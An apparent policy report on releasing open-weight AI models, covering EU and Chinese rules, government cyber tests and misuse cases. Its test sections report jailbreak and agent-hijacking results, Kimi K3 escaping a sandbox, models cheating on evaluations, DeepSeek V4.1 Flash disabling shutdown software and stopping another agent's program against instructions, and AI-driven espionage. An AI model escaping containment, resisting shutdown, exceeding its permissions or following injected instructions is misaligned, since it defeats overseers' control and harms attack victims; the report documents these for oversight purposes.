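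If a developer first offered a model in the EU before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This applies to R1 and Mistral Large 2, and probably to Grok 2.5. xAI published Grok 2.5's weights after the duties began, but people had been using the model since 2024, and the deadline depends on when a company first made the model available in the EU.

The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model, so an update released in 2026 could have until 2027 to comply if its developer built it on a model already on the market in early 2025. This makes sense for small corrections, but less so when later training adds new dangers, such as the hacking ability that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. GLM-5.3 would not qualify for the 2027 deadline if Z.ai first released that base model after August 2025.

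The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

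Some of the requests went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name them, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or any of the others had to explain an open release. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and a request does not mean it has found that a company broke the law.

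The questions about training summaries matter because developers of open models must publish one whatever the model's size. A Chinese developer that uses an MIT licence and releases a model trained with well under 10^25 operations can ignore most of the Act, but must still publish this summary.

### What a fine or recall can do once people have copies

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. Fines are a serious threat to Mistral, which is based in Paris, and to large companies with European business, such as Alibaba. They could be much harder to collect from a Chinese startup with no office, staff or bank account in the EU, though a startup that refused to pay would risk losing European customers.

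A developer that expects a fine for releasing a badly tested model has a reason to test the next one more carefully, even though the fine comes too late for the model already released.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). In September 2026, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could use this power "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company can comply by shutting off European access to a hosted model, but with an open model it can only delete its own files and ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove theirs.

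If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn as too dangerous to sell, hospitals and banks would probably stop using it, and European cloud companies would be reluctant to host it. People planning attacks would keep their copies. The order would therefore reduce ordinary use, including by defenders, more than deliberate misuse. It might still be worthwhile if the main danger came from accidents or from impulsive users who rely on an easy hosted version.

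Open weights make the testing part of enforcement easier, because the AI Office can download the model instead of relying on the developer for access, as it must with a closed model. It can also retrain the model to see what someone could turn it into for misuse. But if it finds something alarming, it can do little about the copies people have already downloaded.

The Commission therefore has the most influence before publication. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models before release. The duty to notify it about a large training run should give it some warning. A developer that hosts its next flagship model for a month before publishing the weights would give the AI Office a realistic chance to intervene. If the developer uploads the weights on launch day without notifying the office, thousands of people may have downloaded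 the model before its first official test.

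## What do Chinese rules say about publishing weights?

China's main AI regulation covers services offered to the public inside China, and publishing weights is not such a service. Under EU law, by contrast, a company that uploads a model's weights for Europeans to download has put the model on the market. As of early December 2026, no Chinese rule in force appeared to require a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing its weights. The Commerce Ministry had proposed treating the release of the most advanced models as an export, with a licence granted automatically.

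### Services inside China

The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. It makes a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public responsible for what the chatbot writes. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Companies test their models' answers for banned content as part of this process. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes the rules for AI services hosted in China as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship.

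The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek therefore has to comply when it runs its chatbot for Chinese users, but uploading the same model to Hugging Face does not by itself trigger the measures. They also don't cover a laboratory that retrains the model for research, or an American company that hosts it for American customers. A Chinese company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot with them is itself responsible for complying.

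The content rules still affect the models people download because, according to Webster, developers build some political restrictions into the weights. But a model that avoids every banned political topic can still be good at hacking.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later. As guidance, the framework carries no penalties, but officials can turn such guidance into standards or binding rules. It is unconfirmed whether either version sets a condition for publishing weights. Webster wrote in August 2026 that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control, which suggests that version 2.0 had not settled this.

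### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

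The bans mostly concern sensitive uses and data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a ban on AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection. It applies if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that such AI can be used for both defence and attack.

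General-purpose models have a separate entry. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export

The phrase "world-leading" in news reports comes from the last condition. The first condition sets a training compute threshold ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that compute. Four Chinese models had crossed the size threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. Qwen4-Max, with 2.4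 trillion parameters, would also cross it, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would not.

The ranking condition could still cover those two. Rankings can be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and ChinaTalk notes that the draft doesn't name a ranking body. GLM-5.3 might qualify through its hacking scores, but a harmless model might also qualify because it was trained efficiently or did unusually well on safety tests. The conditions are better at identifying valuable technology than dangerous technology, so ChinaTalk places this entry among the controls that seem meant mainly to protect intellectual property.

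Like DeepSeek's tiers, the ranking condition depends on what competitors do, so a developer could wait for a model to drop out of the top ten and then export it without a licence. A model above 2 trillion parameters would still need a licence unless the ministries raised the size threshold, which they might do, since they plan to remove outdated technology from the catalogue.

Another entry covers models trained on "important data" and offered as services. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The licence requirement could apply even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list two exceptions: data that anyone can lawfully obtain, and models that meet several safety conditions and whose training data contains no more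 than 0.1% important data.

### Is a public download an export?

The Commerce Ministry's general test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and the ministry treats open release as meeting that test. In a statement reported in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences or similar help, and said that companies would in most cases be able to export as soon as they had reported what they were doing.

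For a model that meets one of the three conditions, the existing measures and the draft would work roughly like this:

| What the Chinese developer does | 2023 measures on AI services | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a public chatbot in China | Covered | Not an export |
| Sells foreign customers access through an API | Not covered | Outside the model controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Not covered | Export, automatic licence possible |
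| Gives a foreign customer private weights | Not covered | Export, licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Not covered | Export, automatic licence possible |
| Shares weights that are already public | Not covered | Outside the controls |

The difference between the last two rows matters most for open models. The controls stop applying to technology once it is in the public domain, so a developer would need permission only for the first release. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. A sensible release criterion would instead give developers a reason to wait until they had finished testing.

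The automatic licence also covers only restricted technology, so a company could not use it to publish a banned malicious-code tool. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can write malicious code. If officials decided that such a model counted as a banned tool, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights, despite the draft's provisions for open-source projects.

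The automatic licence does not depend on a safety test, as far as the ministry has explained it. Akin notes that some details of the simplified procedures are still missing, so the final rules could include one. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also finds it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. He warns that the new requirements could delay or prevent deals in which foreign cloud companies host the best Chinese open models. That should be less of a problem once the weights are public, because cloud companies can then download them.

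### What was in force by December

The consultation closed on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, and there is no sign that the ministries had published a final catalogue by then.

The final text could be quite different. An earlier revision took about a year, from a draft in late 2022 to the final catalogue in December 2023. The law firm Han Kun compared the two in *因时而变* (2024) and found that the ministries had cut more entries in the final version and narrowed some of the new ones on advanced technology after hearing from industry.

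One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The ministry said in answers reprinted by IT之家 that companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration applies when a company licenses technology in China for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. Publishing weights under an MIT licence probably counts, because the licence lets anyone, including people abroad, use the model.

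Companies have to name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price on the form, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). These questions suit a sale better than a public download, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. ChinaTalk noticed that the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be a way to cover open releases.

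Registration does not seem to have delayed the first companies that tried it. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a 22 October report by a social media outlet run by the state broadcaster CCTV, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Both had therefore finished within six days of the announcement. State media had an interest in making the rules look mild, but DeepSeek did update V4.1 Flash on 17 October, which may be one of the releases the outlet was referring to.

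### Xi's speech and the forecasts of a clampdown

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some people read too much into this line when they took it as a commitment to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. The next of Xi's four main points was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed.

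Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control. Open models have given Chinese companies publicity and users around the world, and people who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. The government could stop companies from publishing weights, so Webster concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This conclusion is reasonable, although officials may not have examined each model closely enough to form a view.

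Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a clampdown. Chinese internet users must verify their identities on closely monitored platforms, and the strongest open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Shen (2026) in July that China may decide open models are too dangerous to release as they approach the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos. In November, Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 gave Ding and Anderson a different reason to expect restrictions, saying that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If Li is right, China might restrict a model because it is useful to the state, whether or not releasing it would do much harm.

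China has used the catalogue strategically before. In 2020, according to The Straits Times, it added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought it. Under new registration rules, companies must register any change that puts listed technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects these rules to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

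*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the draft in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that security controls and openness are compatible, and points to the automatic licences. These licences are fairly good evidence against an imminent clampdown, since a government about to stop open releases would have little reason to speed them up. But the draft would also make a later clampdown easier, because companies would already be reporting their most advanced releases in advance, and officials could end the automatic licences without building a new system.

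### How much of the companies' caution does regulation explain?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| First half of the year | Officials begin preparing the export rules |
| 17 July | Xi calls for both openness and control |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces a two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights |
| 16 October | The ministries publish the draft and registration begins |
| Late October | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking ability |
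| Early November | China's economic planning agency says it is speeding up AI safety standards |
| 4 November | Tencent launches Hy4 with reduced hacking ability |
| 16 November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without its weights |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its release policy |

Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's changes to its training both began before the draft appeared, but that is weak evidence that the two companies acted on their own judgement. Officials consulted leading AI companies while preparing the draft, according to etnet, which also quotes two lawyers who mention a version from several months earlier. The report doesn't identify which companies saw that version, but any that did would have had time to adjust their training before October.

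The companies' changes are more informative. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all left out material about attacks, and Tencent and Alibaba kept work on finding and repairing flaws. This resembles the division in the draft, which bans certain attack tools but would license tools for finding flaws. A company would have good reason to make these changes if it worried that officials might treat its model as a banned tool, but also if it just wanted to help defenders more than attackers.

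Companies also had reasons for caution unrelated to Chinese law. Ding and Anderson report that in October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. News like this can put off foreign customers even if no regulator responds.

Regulation is a poorer explanation for why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private. The model is large enough to need a licence under the draft, but open releases would get one automatically, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly completed their open releases under the registration rules a few weeks earlier. Alibaba may have worried that the final rules would be stricter, but if that was its main concern, it had a reason to publish the weights quickly, while it only had to register.

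DeepSeek's policy is also much more demanding than the draft. It includes an ethics committee, a comparison with other models in each risk area, and a test without service-layer safeguards, none of which the ministries proposed. Government pressure could still have been part of DeepSeek's motive, since it may have hoped to influence the coming safety standards or to show officials that it could regulate itself. But it chose the conditions itself, and under the draft it could probably have kept publishing weights without them.

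## What have independent tests found in the released models?

DeepSeek plans to compare each new model with the best open and closed ones, and outside testers have made similar comparisons since 2025. Some of the most detailed results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In mid-2026 they found that the strongest Chinese open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at hacking, and that the Chinese models' refusals rarely interfered with the tests. Much less is public about tests in biology.

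### How far do open models trail at hacking?

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the gap. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models launched four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

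To get a figure like this, testers find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two launches. In the first of its two kinds of test, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which launched five months earlier.

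The second kind of test uses simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking, so the headline range makes V4 Pro look slightly better than it is. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be unable to keep to a long plan.

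AISI limits its conclusion to hacking because it tested nothing else. CAISI's broader tests suggest that this caution is sensible. Like AISI, CAISI found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model closer overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a gap of four months at hacking and six months overall.

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated an overall gap of about eight months, while DeepSeek's own results had implied about two. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept some questions private so that developers could not train on them. However, CAISI and AISI both tested the April preview, not the stronger version that followed in August.

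### What a gap in months can hide

CAISI's overall scores show how much ability can separate models launched a few months apart. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

On CAISI's ability scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

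The gap between open and closed models can shrink when measured in months while the difference in ability grows, if closed models suddenly improve. AISI says such an improvement came in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July, went only part of the way. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after its launch, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks that use known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

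| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Public | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US closed models | Private | 57% (Mythos Preview) | 28.5 |

The ExploitBench scores are not perfectly comparable, because the figure for Mythos Preview comes from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, in which GLM-5.2 scored 21%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in an average of 20. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and models were not penalized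 for setting off alarms, so a well-run company should be a harder target.

The next open model, GLM-5.3, may have come much closer. Z.ai launched it in August and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, near the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. If that score is accurate, an open model nearly matched the April jump on this test about four months later. Z.ai has a commercial reason to report high scores, but its figure of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 was close to what the government testers found, which makes its GLM-5.3 figure more credible.

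For a criminal, the practical gap between K3 and the American models may also be smaller than the gap in ability. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their filters switched off, but the public gets those models with the filters on, while anyone who downloads K3 gets all the ability the testers measured.

AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4 Pro sometimes succeeded by luck, but not if it always stopped at the same step.

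### Do the models refuse harmful requests?

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated version of R1, responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

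CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on the same version of R1 were, on average, 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. A company using the model has more reason to protect against hijacking, since it would be the victim, than to worry about the 94%, where the victims are other people.

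CAISI ran these tests on downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The DeepSeek results therefore exclude the effect of any filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The American models tested included gpt-oss, which also has public weights, so openness may not explain the whole difference.

CAISI covered less in its next two evaluations. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and political censorship but gave no rates for harmful compliance or hijacking. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, which has little to do with whether the weights are dangerous. The May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

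CAISI returned to safeguards with GLM-5.2 in July 2026:

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with known attacks | 31 public attacks, placed in simulated emails, calendars and documents | No successful hijacking |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Automated search for attacks that work on the particular model | Held out longer than other open models, but less long than US closed models |
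| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests with a clearly stated harmful purpose | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| Attack development | 10 ExploitBench tasks, up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Scored for compliance and detail | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models |

GLM-5.2 usually refused openly harmful requests, but it helped build attacks when the task wasn't presented as harmful. This supports the doubts about Mistral's refusal score for Large 4, which also came largely from openly harmful requests. K3's safeguards failed to stop it from developing attacks, and AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals with little effort.

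When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a downloader would, and left the American models' filters on. This is a fair comparison of what users get, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai's refusal training was worse than Anthropic's. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and did no adversarial fine-tuning, so the results are a lower bound on how much the model could be misused.

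CAISI has a political interest in the results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its 2025 findings as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found no successful hijacking of GLM-5.2 with known attacks. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones, but it later found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI's similar estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability also supports CAISI's findings, although the two institutes work together and share some tests.

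The American mandate also affects which models CAISI examines. CAISI has a stronger reason to test DeepSeek's weights than Mistral's or xAI's, so its results can't show whether Chinese open models have weaker safeguards than French ones or Grok.

### Kimi K3 outside its test environment

Other testers have looked at what models do without being told to. In August 2026, researchers reported that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment for running tests. Frontier Security, an American research firm, ran the test independently with software that AISI gives away, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Ding and Anderson later described the sandbox as an environment from AISI, which could be misread to mean that AISI ran the test.

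The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reports that K3 used a network misconfiguration in the sandbox software. The model reached information outside the test but did not try to break into other companies' websites. Frontier's researchers took the incident as evidence that K3 lacks guardrails. They also said that other strong reasoning models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The incident is therefore weak evidence of a fault specific to K3.

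Closed models behave similarly. In July, AISI said that every model it had tested for cheating on hacking evaluations had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating here means taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview.

### When DeepSeek's model met a shutdown warning

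In October 2026, Fangcun ran 34 independent evaluations of DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, The Straits Times reports. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

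The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model mostly disabled the software to finish its task. A model with a settled aim of staying switched on would be unlikely to change so much after one instruction. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job" could override caution. This makes the problem easier to manage, since a company can add the instruction if it knows one is needed.

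Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, so its results describe the hosted service. A downloaded copy running under someone else's instructions might do better or worse. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail. The findings matter mainly for accidents, because an attacker who runs a private copy is unlikely to install shutdown software.

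### What DeepSeek added to an espionage campaign

Tests estimate what people could do with a model, but security companies sometimes observe actual attacks. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, published by CrowdStrike on 29 October 2026, describes the DeepSeek-aided attacks in 14 countries by Vapor Panda, the company's name for a hacking group linked to China. Over 11 days in October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms.

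The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model tools and divides an attack among several agents. It ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

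AI seems to have added speed and breadth more than new skills. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the techniques as familiar. A human operator gave instructions at important points and, in one intrusion, supplied keys from old leaks. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person typing by hand might issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, so the attackers did not necessarily get 37 times as much done. But the agents could pursue several routes into a network at once. CrowdStrike, quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, thinks this let one operator handle more targets than they could manually.

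It is less clear how much the campaign depended on DeepSeek in particular, because ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, and this campaign supports her view. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate.

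### Did the attackers need open weights?

The published accounts of the campaign don't show how Vapor Panda reached the DeepSeek model. It could have used DeepSeek's API, bought access from another company that hosts the public weights, or run the model on its own machines. If it used the API, DeepSeek had a chance to notice and close the account, and the campaign is evidence of poor monitoring. In the other two cases, the attackers relied on open weights.

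Cost is weak evidence of whether attackers used hosted access or ran their own copy of a model. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents in one intrusion processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. CAISI lists DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro as $1.74 per million new input tokens, or $0.0145 per million for text that the service has recently stored. At those rates, the input would have cost between about $20 and $2,400, depending on how much the agents reread. This estimate leaves out the cost of the model's answers and assumes that the group used V4 Pro, which is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a spying group could easily afford hosted access and would have had little financial reason to buy the hardware, though it might have wanted a private copy for secrecy.

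Earlier that month, CrowdStrike had reported on four other groups that attacked targets including healthcare organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia between May and August. The groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's closed Claude models, along with DeepSeek's open-weight ones, and got round the safeguards on both, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. They could have used DeepSeek for everything, so their preference for Claude suggests that they valued its ability more than freedom from monitoring.

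CrowdStrike could study those groups because they had left their systems exposed on the web. More careful attackers would be harder to detect and are also the most likely to run private copies, so recorded cases probably understate the misuse of downloaded weights, though nobody knows by how much.

The security firm TeamT5 gives the clearest hint that openness itself attracts attackers. It said in August that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, and that DeepSeek's models were popular partly because hackers could customise them. But TeamT5 could not always identify which model the hackers had used, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, and other changes could explain part of the increase.

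CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks like these, so it benefits when people worry about them. However, it isn't the only source for its main finding, because Microsoft and Google have also reported attacks using ARTEX.

### The missing evidence on biology

Outside testers have published much less about biological weapons. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, so an answer full of mistakes could get the same score as an expert one.

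In July 2026, the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside tests.

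OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot measured knowledge relevant to biological risk, but OpenAI is a competitor and was justifying its own release. In a more useful test, biologists would grade the accuracy of a model's answers before and after someone retrained it not to refuse.

Testers have a good reason to keep some of this work private, since an attacker could use a detailed ranking to choose which model to download. AISI or CAISI may already have unpublished results. They could still release an overall comparison with the best closed models without revealing the questions, as AISI did for hacking. Until someone does, a developer that claims its weights add little biological risk has no public, independent measurement to support the claim.

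## Is it reasonable to publish weights without written criteria?

Testing a model and publishing the conditions it must meet for release are separate steps, and a good reason to skip one may not justify skipping the other. In 2025, DeepSeek may have tested its models carefully while publishing nothing about how it decided to release them, if the report of its private risk evaluations is right. xAI published a framework in the month it released Grok 2.5, but the framework did not deal with releasing weights.

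### The case for releasing without them

Written criteria would probably have made no difference to the first open models. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, was weak by today's standards, so almost any sensible policy would have allowed it. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes how monitoring open models instead of restricting them would give officials time to hire staff and learn about the technology, while researchers and companies kept the benefits of open weights.

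Even so, NTIA wanted the government to write criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are released, and to publish the results where possible.

The argument that a model is too weak to need release criteria also becomes less convincing as models improve. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In September 2026, Mozilla put the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A developer that still considers its model too weak to matter could make that its criterion, as DeepSeek did with its L1 tier, and would need only one sentence and a test score to do so.

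The broadest defence of openness is an open letter of 24 July 2026, written while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Palantir, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, appear on the longer list in Microsoft's edition. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave the total as 235 on 2 August. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

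The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Competition among companies that build, adapt and host these models brings prices down. Customers keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier, which is also Mistral's main argument. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If many people can examine a model, they can find its faults and develop safeguards.

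These are good reasons to have open models, but they don't justify publishing a particular model untested. With a release criterion, the public would lose only the benefits of models that fail it. OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Nvidia all signed the letter and have safety frameworks, so they evidently see no contradiction between the two. Competition is the most serious of these arguments against criteria, because a small developer may not be able to afford testing. Exempting models below a certain level of ability would solve most of that problem.

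Scrutiny is, if anything, a reason to publish criteria as well as weights. People who download a model can test it, but they can't judge the decision to release it unless they know which criteria the developer used. According to the signatories, open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The same could be true of release decisions.

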